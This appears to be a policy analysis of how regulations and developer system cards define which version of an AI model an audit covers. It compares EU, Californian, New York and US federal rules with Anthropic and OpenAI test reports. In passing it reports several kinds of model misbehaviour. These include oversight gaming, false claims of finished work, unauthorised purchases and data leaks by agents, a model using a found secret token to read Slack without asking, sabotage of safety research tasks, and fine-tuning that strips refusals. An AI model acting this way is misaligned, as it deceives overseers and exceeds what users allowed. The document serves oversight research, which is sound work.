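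The campaign group that tells Model M to promote its candidates has built a system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so the group's chatbot probably counts as high-risk. Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, from 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and providers of public services, so it probably wouldn't apply to the campaign group.

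The boundary between models and systems is less clear than the two sets of duties suggest, partly because the Act defines general-purpose models without first defining "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most official definitions to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment. By 2024 one OECD memorandum contained five descriptions, ranging from a "core component" of a system to any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system, but lawmakers borrowed its vocabulary to assign responsibility.

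Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. That definition puts Model M's system prompt, filters and harness in the system, so certifying the model would be close to certifying the weights.

Two cases show why the boundary between the model and the system built around it matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chat app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have stayed in the weights. A regulator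 can therefore approve a repaired system even if its model still has the original fault.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

Developers keep changing their models by training them further, compressing them and merging sets of weights. The Commission concedes that this makes it difficult to say where one model stops and the next begins, so it reads the word "model" broadly. Under this reading, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which builds general capabilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the same provider develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model.

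Suppose Model M's developer finishes pre-training in January, trains the model to refuse harmful requests in March, releases it in May and replaces that snapshot in September. The Commission would count all of this as one model, although an engineer would count at least three sets of weights. A copy compressed to make it cheaper to run would also fall within that model's lifecycle.

The broad definition is compatible with treating changed weights as a new audit object until somebody has tested them, because the two rules serve different purposes. Under the broad definition, the provider's duty to assess risk continues for as long as the model is in use, whatever the provider calls each release. The definition doesn't extend earlier test results to later versions. A company could truthfully say that Model M passed a neutrality audit in May and that Model M is on sale in December, even if nobody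 has tested the December weights.

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, multiplied by the amount of training data, $D$. If the model stays the same size, the test becomes

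$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} \approx \frac{N D_{\text{mod}}}{N D_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{D_{\text{mod}}}{D_{\text{orig}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

If Model M learned from 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on more than five trillion. A party activist who trained it on 1,000 leaflets of 1,000 tokens each, ten times over, would use ten million tokens, one 500,000th of that amount. Yet that could be enough to make the model partisan, since eight training steps undid the refusals Proud and Fram had trained into Qwen3-8B.

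A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{25}$ operations (about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$). The Commission admits that few modifications may reach these levels and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The criterion is a sensible way to avoid burdening every small company that fine-tunes a model, but a poor guide to whether a values audit is still valid after fine-tuning.

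Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify because the customer supplies the examples while the original provider keeps the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of which of them has modified the model, and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the customer's partisan version could be another stage in Model M's lifecycle.

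The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so providers have good reason to follow its reading.

### The versions a code of practice adds together

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a wider code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way for providers of models with systemic risk to comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office now expects providers either to have signed it or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply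 to only five to 15 providers. If Model M is not a model with systemic risk, none of what follows applies to it.

Under the chapter's glossary, one model has many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In assessments of systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

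That is a good answer to the problem of reasoning settings, because a company must test both the most advanced version and the cautious one that most people use. When a provider compares two models, though, "model" means a single version, so readers have to check which sense applies.

The code's glossary also differs from Sun and colleagues' definition in treating two copies of the same weights with different tools as two versions of a model, rather than one model inside two systems. Recital 2 of the chapter limits the chapter to providers of models, "and not AI systems", but also requires them to consider the system architecture, other software that may surround the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

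Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the versions on the market and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including its principles, which instructions take priority when they conflict, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. For a values auditor, this specification is at least as useful as the prompt. If Model M's developer wrote that the model should treat all parties alike, an auditor can compare the model's behaviour with that aim instead of inventing a standard.

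The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The measure also covers the developer's own system prompt, but not the thousands that other companies write.

### When the report has to change

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident, a material change in how products use the model, or a material change in what the model can do or tends to do. The last might come from more training, new tools or extra inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering), so a new "max" reasoning setting could require an update even if the weights stayed fixed. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it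 must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

This is broader than a hash of the weights, which stays the same when a company adds web search. But it depends on the provider's judgement of what is material to systemic risk. When Anthropic added rules about voting advice to the Claude Opus 5 prompt, users asking which party to choose could have got different answers, but that edit seems unlikely to undermine a case about cyberattacks or loss of control.

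Providers send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities, tools and other means of acting haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. A system prompt on file could therefore be months out of date, even before counting unannounced changes.

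The exception for similarly safe models matters more for values than it first appears. It lets a provider rely on an older "safe reference model" if three conditions hold:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities.
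- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Developers have to measure only capabilities. Suppose a smaller Model M scores below the original on every benchmark but is much more likely to mislead voters. It passes the second condition, because the benchmarks measure only what it can do. The third condition covers propensities, but only known differences, and a developer that never tested for this one wouldn't know about it. Lower capability is decent evidence that a model can't design a weapon, but it is hardly any evidence about honesty, and a weaker model may well make more false statements.

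### What testers receive, and whether values count

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires companies to test models with strong methods for drawing out what a model can do and tends to do, including extra computing power, better tools and fine-tuning. Their testing must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. It must also match the expected conditions of use, such as by using an equivalent harness and tools, taking into account products the company plans or that already exist for similar models. Testing Model M through a bare API call would not be enough if the developer expected people to use it mainly in an app with web search.

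Testing teams get adequate access, which includes the following "as appropriate":

- activations, gradients and the raw scores from which software samples each word
- chains of thought
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version
- the system prompt, the specification and past test results

The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access, but a company can go without them if it searches early and finds none, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. After release, an "adequate number" of independent evaluators should also get free access to the most capable version of the model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, with chains of thought where available.

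These requirements are strong for testing capabilities, but their emphasis on drawing out the most a model can do makes them less suited to testing values. A tester who fine-tunes Model M and tries hundreds of prompts learns how partisan it can become, but a voter wants to know how partisan it usually is. The requirement to match real conditions of use helps because it makes testers consider ordinary conversations. The duty on providers to keep monitoring the model inside their own products also helps.

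The chapter lists a model's propensities that may be sources of systemic risk, including "misalignment with human values", misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. That list is close to the definition of a values audit, but a provider examines these propensities for their contribution to systemic risk and doesn't have to certify that they are absent. The provider's risk tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

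A slight lean towards one party does not seem to count as a systemic risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can be biased too. The chapter's named risk of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs, which hardly describes a lean that nobody planned. There is still a case for counting it, because the chapter mentions risks to democratic processes and treats the number of users as relevant, and a small lean in a model with hundreds of millions of users could affect a close election. The case would be stronger for a capable model that someone had set up to persuade millions of voters covertly.

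### What the Commission can inspect

The code relies on companies to report on themselves. Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission check by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026 and now in force, sets out what access the Commission can request.

Under Article 2, the Commission must issue a decision specifying the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include APIs, internal access, source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can extend to every level of access the provider's own employees have.

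This goes well beyond holding the weights. With the hosting infrastructure, an evaluator could check which snapshot is answering. With employee-level access, they could probably read the live system prompt and remove components one at a time, as xAI did after the "MechaHitler" posts. Providers must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the test. If an API filter blocked an evaluator's requests, as one blocked every harmful request to Claude Opus 4.8 in *AIR-BENCH Live*, the evaluator could cite that rule to ask for a way around the filter.

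Under Article 2, the Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This prevents the provider from seeing the questions and training a model to answer them.

Article 92 allows evaluations only to check a provider's compliance when its documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It doesn't give a general power to certify political neutrality. The request goes to the model's provider, so it might not reach a reseller that hosts Model M with a different template or an extra prompt.

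The Commission had apparently not used this power by late November 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office began by asking for documents. Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

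The language became tougher on 11 September, when a Commission spokesman said it could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, a question that a recall order would have to settle. Under the guidelines' broad meaning of "model", recalling Model M might mean withdrawing every snapshot. If the weights were open, no order could retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

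The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That isn't evidence that the Commission used Article 92, which empowers the Commission, not ENISA. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

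Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, after AI agents hacked outside organisations. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the lifecycle rule, the Commission has a good argument that an escaped model is the same model as one already on sale if it is a new version of it. The argument is weaker if the escaped model comes from a new pre-training run.

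Even full access wouldn't settle every dispute about a safety claim. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers still partly decide what "frontier" and "safe" mean, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that makes these decisions visible without dictating them. For Model M, one such decision is whether to define neutrality as equal willingness to answer or as equally kind answers. An inspector with access to the weights might still not know why the developer chose one definition over the other.

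### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU's AI Act uses very similar words to define an AI *system* rather than a model. Sun and colleagues trace the EU wording to the OECD.

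The definition of a "frontier model" is more concrete. It covers a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", ten times the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so later work becomes part of the model's history, as under the EU rules. Prompts and filters add no training compute, so they can't turn a smaller model into a frontier model.

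Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An app, an API and a download all seem to qualify. Giving somebody access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a company can give an auditor access before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

One of those duties is to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might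 have to report it, but outsiders can read each company's rule and check whether the company followed it.

The report covers basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't give those evaluators a right of access or require developers to publish the system prompt.

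California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Model M's party preference falls far short of that. The law comes closer to regulating values where it covers honesty towards developers. A reportable safety incident can include a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An audit of whether Model M accepts oversight would therefore be relevant in California, but not an audit of its politics.

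New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators that bring it close to the Californian law. Both laws are aimed at models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but the amendments rewrote much of that bill, so its wording is a poor guide to the final law's duties. As in California, those duties concern catastrophic harm, not political balance.

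### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

The US federal government has gone further by setting requirements for the values of the models it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The other requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

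The order addresses the property itself, and Model M's certificate would be directly relevant to a sale. The order's standard is contested because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a political judgement. The order also sets no test or pass mark, although outside auditors have proposed assurance levels for claims of this sort.

The word "intentionally" limits the ban. Suppose Model M leans towards one party because more of its training data happened to come from that party's supporters. The ban may not apply because the developer didn't encode the lean on purpose, although an agency could still object that the model isn't neutral. If the developer wrote the same lean into a secret system prompt, the breach would be clear. An auditor who measures answers can find both leans but can't tell them apart without internal company documents.

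The order lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and tells officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The White House budget office, OMB, turned this into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04 of 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures.

As a minimum, agencies are to obtain four things from vendors:

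- an acceptable use policy
- cards that describe the model, the system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

When an agency needs to know more, it can ask about training and system prompts, bias evaluations, controls that the customer can set, and changes made by companies between the developer and the agency. These requests cover most of the layers around the weights, including changes made by resellers, whom the EU's model rules mostly leave out, but nobody has to open the weights to inspection. An agency could therefore learn that Model M's prompt is even-handed and still be unable to check whether the model would be even-handed without it.

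### The texts applied to Model M

The table assumes that Model M is large enough for each text to apply and that its developer has signed the EU code.

| Text | Object named | Access required | Change that triggers a new assessment | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act with the European Commission's guidelines | Model M throughout its lifecycle, by any access path | Documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | None in particular: risk assessment is continuous. Another company becomes a provider at about a third of the original compute | A small fine-tune can make the model partisan without creating a new provider |
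| Code of practice, safety chapter | All versions that together create the systemic risk | For testers, as appropriate: chains of thought, internal data and a helpful-only version | Anything that materially undermines the safety case, such as new training, tools or reasoning compute | An ordinary party lean probably isn't a systemic risk |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | The model under evaluation, with the elements needed to test it | On request: API, weights, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | None: the Commission decides when to evaluate | No known use by late November 2026; resellers may be out of reach |
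| California SB 53 | A frontier model, by training compute | None for outside auditors | A new model or a "substantially modified" one, by the developer's own criteria | Political balance and system prompts |
| New York RAISE Act | A frontier model, by training compute | No general right for outside auditors | Close to California's, from 1 January 2027 | Political balance; not yet in force |
| Federal order and memo M-26-04 | The language model an agency buys, judged by its outputs | Cards and policies; on request, prompts, evaluations and later modifications | None in the order; a contract can add one | Unintended leans, and everyone who isn't a federal customer |

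Suppose the developer adds a hidden line to the app's prompt that nudges undecided voters towards the governing party. In the EU, Model M is still the same model, and the company would have to update its report only if it thought the nudge undermined its case on systemic risk. It probably should think that if the nudge operates at the scale of a national election. In California, the line is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. A federal agency using the app would have the clearest complaint, because the developer encoded a partisan judgement on purpose and hid it from users.

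The federal complaint becomes weaker if a new snapshot produces the same lean by accident. The EU code is more useful in that case because it lists further training that materially changes a model's propensities as one example of a reason to reassess. But the developer has to notice the change first, and none of these texts requires it to ask the 1,200 questions again.

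## What developers' system cards say was tested

The public can rarely read the reports that developers send to the AI Office, so a voter who wanted to know how Model M's developer had tested it would probably start with the system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards are long, and they report on several versions of a model under one name. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, as Willison (2026) notes in *10th June 2026*.

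Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the company tested the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and that it will note which of the two models each test used. This is a good rule, but Anthropic's own staff have mislabeled models, and readers are likely to confuse them too. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. In the changelog of an earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, the company acknowledges that something "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6".

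### Early snapshots and helpful-only versions

A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training and can test them to catch problems before the model is finished. If a half-trained Model M favours one party, the developer can still change the rest of the training.

Testing early snapshots can also expose behavior that tests of the finished model miss. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra at several points in training for what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A later snapshot might still do this without writing the reasoning down.

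A test result from an early snapshot is weak evidence about the released model, because training continues after the test. Suppose an early snapshot of Model M favours one political party in 8% of its answers and the final version does so in 1%. The certificate should report the 1%, though a careful auditor would ask whether training had removed the lean or only taught the model to avoid showing it on that test.

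Outside testers have to finish before launch, so they may get a version from shortly before the final one. Apollo Research had three days with a version of Astra that OpenAI describes as "near-final" and "representative". Readers have to rely on OpenAI's word that it was representative.

The older models used for comparison in a card can also change. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may therefore not be the version described in Sol's own card, and a reader who combines figures from the two cards could be comparing Astra with two versions of Sol.

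Developers use helpful-only versions to measure capabilities. Anthropic used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. The test measured skill at manipulation, so even a clear result would not have shown how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use.

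Developers also switch off safeguards to get a worst-case estimate. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult, potentially harmful conversations without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. It also ran its own jailbreak tests without production safeguards. But it kept its protections for teenagers in place when it tested behaviour towards users under 18, and the testing firm Gray Swan attacked a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" with hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI reports all of these results under the name "Astra", whichever safeguards were on.

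The table covers the tests closest to a values audit. Its last column lists information missing from the summary of Anthropic's card or from OpenAI's description of the test.

| Test | Version | Safeguards and instructions | Setting | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmful requests | Mythos 5.1, final snapshot | With and without the claude.ai system prompt | Single requests and longer conversations | Size of the prompt's effect |
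| Anthropic: influence campaigns | Mythos 5.1, helpful-only | No safeguards | Agent working on simulated people | Harness |
| Anthropic: behavioural audit | Mythos 5.1, final snapshot | Not given in the summary | Automated test scenarios | Reasoning effort, system prompts |
| Anthropic: internal use | Mythos 5.1 | Classifiers and permission checks | Monitoring of internal deployment | Number of completions |
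| OpenAI: difficult conversations | Astra | No system-level safeguards | Examples based on real use | Snapshot, reasoning effort, product prompt |
| OpenAI: users under 18 | Astra | Teen protections on | Hard examples based on real use | Snapshot, reasoning effort |
| OpenAI: deception | Astra, maximum effort | Standard developer prompt removed | Coding, and a task with no search tool | Snapshot |
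| OpenAI: workplace agents | Astra | With and without a confirmation policy | Realistic office software | Snapshot, reasoning effort |
| OpenAI: coding simulation | Astra | Production system prompt | Production harness, simulated tools | Snapshot, reasoning effort |
| OpenAI: Apollo's deception tests | Astra, near-final, two efforts | Reasoning visible to the tester | Six test environments | Safeguards |

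The behavioural audit is the broadest of these. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how Anthropic ran it on Mythos Preview in April, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An AI investigator set the model's system prompt and played both the user and the tools. It could also write the start of the model's reply, or rewind the conversation and try again. A second AI scored the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. This is a good way to look for rare bad behaviour, but it tests the model in situations the investigator made up, so its scores don't estimate how often someone using the Claude app will meet that behaviour.

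OpenAI's card for its voice model GPT-Live-1 describes something closer to a product test. The model can delegate difficult work to other OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested it with delegation switched on, "matching the deployment context".

### An honesty result without the usual instructions

The two deception tests in the Astra card show how much the missing instructions matter. In the first, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and counted misleading claims in the final message, including false reports that the model had finished something, checked it, or was still working in the background. The second tested whether a model would admit that its search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol did four times as badly as Astra on the first test and ten times as badly on the second.

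OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without its standard developer prompt, which all its own products include and which is meant to prevent this kind of deception. The test therefore covered Astra at maximum effort in a set-up that no ChatGPT user gets. The result supports the claim that Astra is less inclined than Sol to mislead people without a reminder not to. It doesn't measure how much more honest ChatGPT became when OpenAI introduced Astra.

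Suppose Sol misleads users in 8% of such tasks and Astra in 2%, a fourfold gap. If the developer prompt prevents three-quarters of Sol's lapses and half of Astra's, the rates in the product fall to 2% and 1%, a twofold gap. The prompt could also help Astra more and widen the gap. Businesses that call the API write their own instructions, so the published ratio may fit them better than it fits ChatGPT users, at least at maximum effort.

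Instructions can also make a model less honest. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. The claude.ai system prompt, by contrast, improved the model's behaviour on harmful requests. An auditor certifying that Mythos 5.1 "is honest" would have to specify whose instructions the model was following.

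A certificate would also have to specify which kind of honesty it covers. When Anthropic asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up, Mythos 5.1 answered more often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Someone who dislikes confident mistakes would still call the increase in wrong answers a step backwards.

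Scores for political balance have the same problem. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model scored 94.5% for even-handedness. A voter would need to know whether the prompts used to produce such a score included the Claude app's rules on politics.

### Agents with and without a confirmation policy

OpenAI's published agent tests include the comparison that its honesty tests lack. OpenAI tested four models in realistic office software, including email, messaging and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or accounts, but each could be done safely. OpenAI counted outcomes such as unapproved purchases and private data sent to the wrong place.

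OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. OpenAI labels the version without it "Base Model", which is confusing because that term usually means a model that has only been pre-trained.

| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
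|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, no policy | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, with policy | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

OpenAI concludes from its browsing and workplace tests that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. The figures support this with and without the policy, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the policy is included. Without the policy, Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times Astra's, and with it, Sol's rate is 2.7 times Astra's.

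The instructions alone lowered Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions to 7.4%, close to Astra's 6.8% without them. The instructions seem to have much the same effect on Sol as training had on Astra. They hardly changed Astra's rate of data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%.

The order of the models also changes, with Luna doing slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it. The gaps are small enough that chance may explain them, but a company choosing between the two on these results would pick Sol from one row and Luna from the other. The row with the policy is the relevant one for someone using the default product. A business that writes its own instructions for an agent can't assume it will get either result.

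OpenAI's other large agent test resembled a product even more closely. It was the replay of employees' past coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation before the final turn and had each model write a new final turn, using the real Codex harness and system prompt. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to help it do so. A monitor read the tested model's reasoning and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

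The set-up was fairly realistic. When a judge had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In one task that led to a serious flag, Astra was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for login credentials became more common. Because each model wrote only the last turn, the test would probably miss problems that build up slowly over a long job.

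OpenAI says the results are most useful for judging the risk of using Astra inside the company, because outsiders' work differs from its employees'. OpenAI leaves out this caveat when it reports the halving of serious flags in its launch summary, and on the launch page it calls Astra the most aligned model in the world. The simulation supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol on OpenAI's own coding work, but not a world ranking, because it included no other company's models.

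### The difficulty for readers

Developers have good reasons to test several versions, but readers often can't tell which result applies to the version they use, and marketing pages make this harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the November model, has a benchmark table with a column headed "Fable 5.2", but the two cybersecurity scores and the protein-design score in that column come from Mythos 5.2. On one of the cybersecurity tests, the GPT-6 Astra column shows a score for a different product, GPT-6 Cyber, and the Claude Opus 5.5 column shows a score obtained without safeguards.

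Small labels in the cells show all this, but the note below the table gives a default safeguards setting only for the Claude models. Readers can't tell from the note whether Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was tested with safeguards on.

A summary can also be accurate about one version but give readers the wrong idea of the whole. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects to where Anthropic put some setbacks in the June card, which reports them quietly beneath a reassuring headline. One is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

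Finding the right system card can take work. OpenAI's list of these documents, *Deployment safety*, includes GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. Astra also runs the always-on agents called dots, which the original card didn't cover. OpenAI added an appendix about them almost four weeks after launch.

Developers could fix much of this by stating next to every headline number which version of the model was tested. Suppose Model M favours a party in 0.5% of answers in the app, 2% through the API and 9% in a helpful-only version. A voter needs the first figure, a business that builds on the API needs the second, and a researcher studying what the training achieved may want all three. If the system card said only that "Model M is 98% neutral", none of them could tell which version the figure described.

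### One set of weights sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos are the clearest current case of one model sold under two names. Anthropic describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations, although any Claude Enterprise customer can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

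The September card involves a third object, the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic tested. Anthropic writes that this version "has no safeguards", while the Mythos 5.1 it offers to customers has "more permissive" ones. So the tested version is closer to the bare weights than either product.

Anthropic has already argued that one values result can cover both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its June alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, and Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's level "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise refers to both models as Mythos unless a difference matters.

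A little arithmetic shows when this is safe. Put the same questions to the tested Mythos and to Fable, with the same prompts and settings, and let $q$ be the share of Fable's replies that its safeguards change in any way. On all the other replies, the same weights are answering the same text. If $p_M$ and $p_F$ are the rates of some bad behaviour in Mythos and Fable, then

$$|p_F - p_M| \le q$$

Questions about political parties should rarely trigger a filter for biology or hacking. If the safeguards affect one in 1,000 replies to these questions, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so one certificate of political balance can cover both. But if the safeguards affect half the replies about computer security, the rates there could differ by up to 50 points, and the Mythos result is almost no guide.

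In most Claude apps, Anthropic sends queries flagged for cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Claude Opus 5, so the responses to those queries reflect the values of different weights. The behavioural audit in Anthropic's September system card has a section on the effect of these fallbacks.

Findings about honesty are harder to apply to both names, because a safeguard can itself mislead users. The June card disclosed new measures that made Claude less effective at helping people build leading language models. Willison highlighted that users wouldn't be able to tell when this was happening. He reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Wired it would make Fable 5's safeguards of this kind visible.

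Even if an audit of the weights had found a model that always tried its best and admitted its failures, a researcher using Fable could still have received deliberately weakened help that looked like the model's best effort. The statement "it never hides that it is holding back" could therefore be true of the weights but not of the product. It could later become true of the product too, without any change to the weights or the name.

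The sensible arrangement is one certificate for the shared weights, with a short supplement for each product. The supplement would report how often the safeguards activated during the test, what they did, and whether the user could see it.

### Which models the value documents cover

A values audit also needs a standard, and both companies publish one. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. It applies to mainline, general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says that some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

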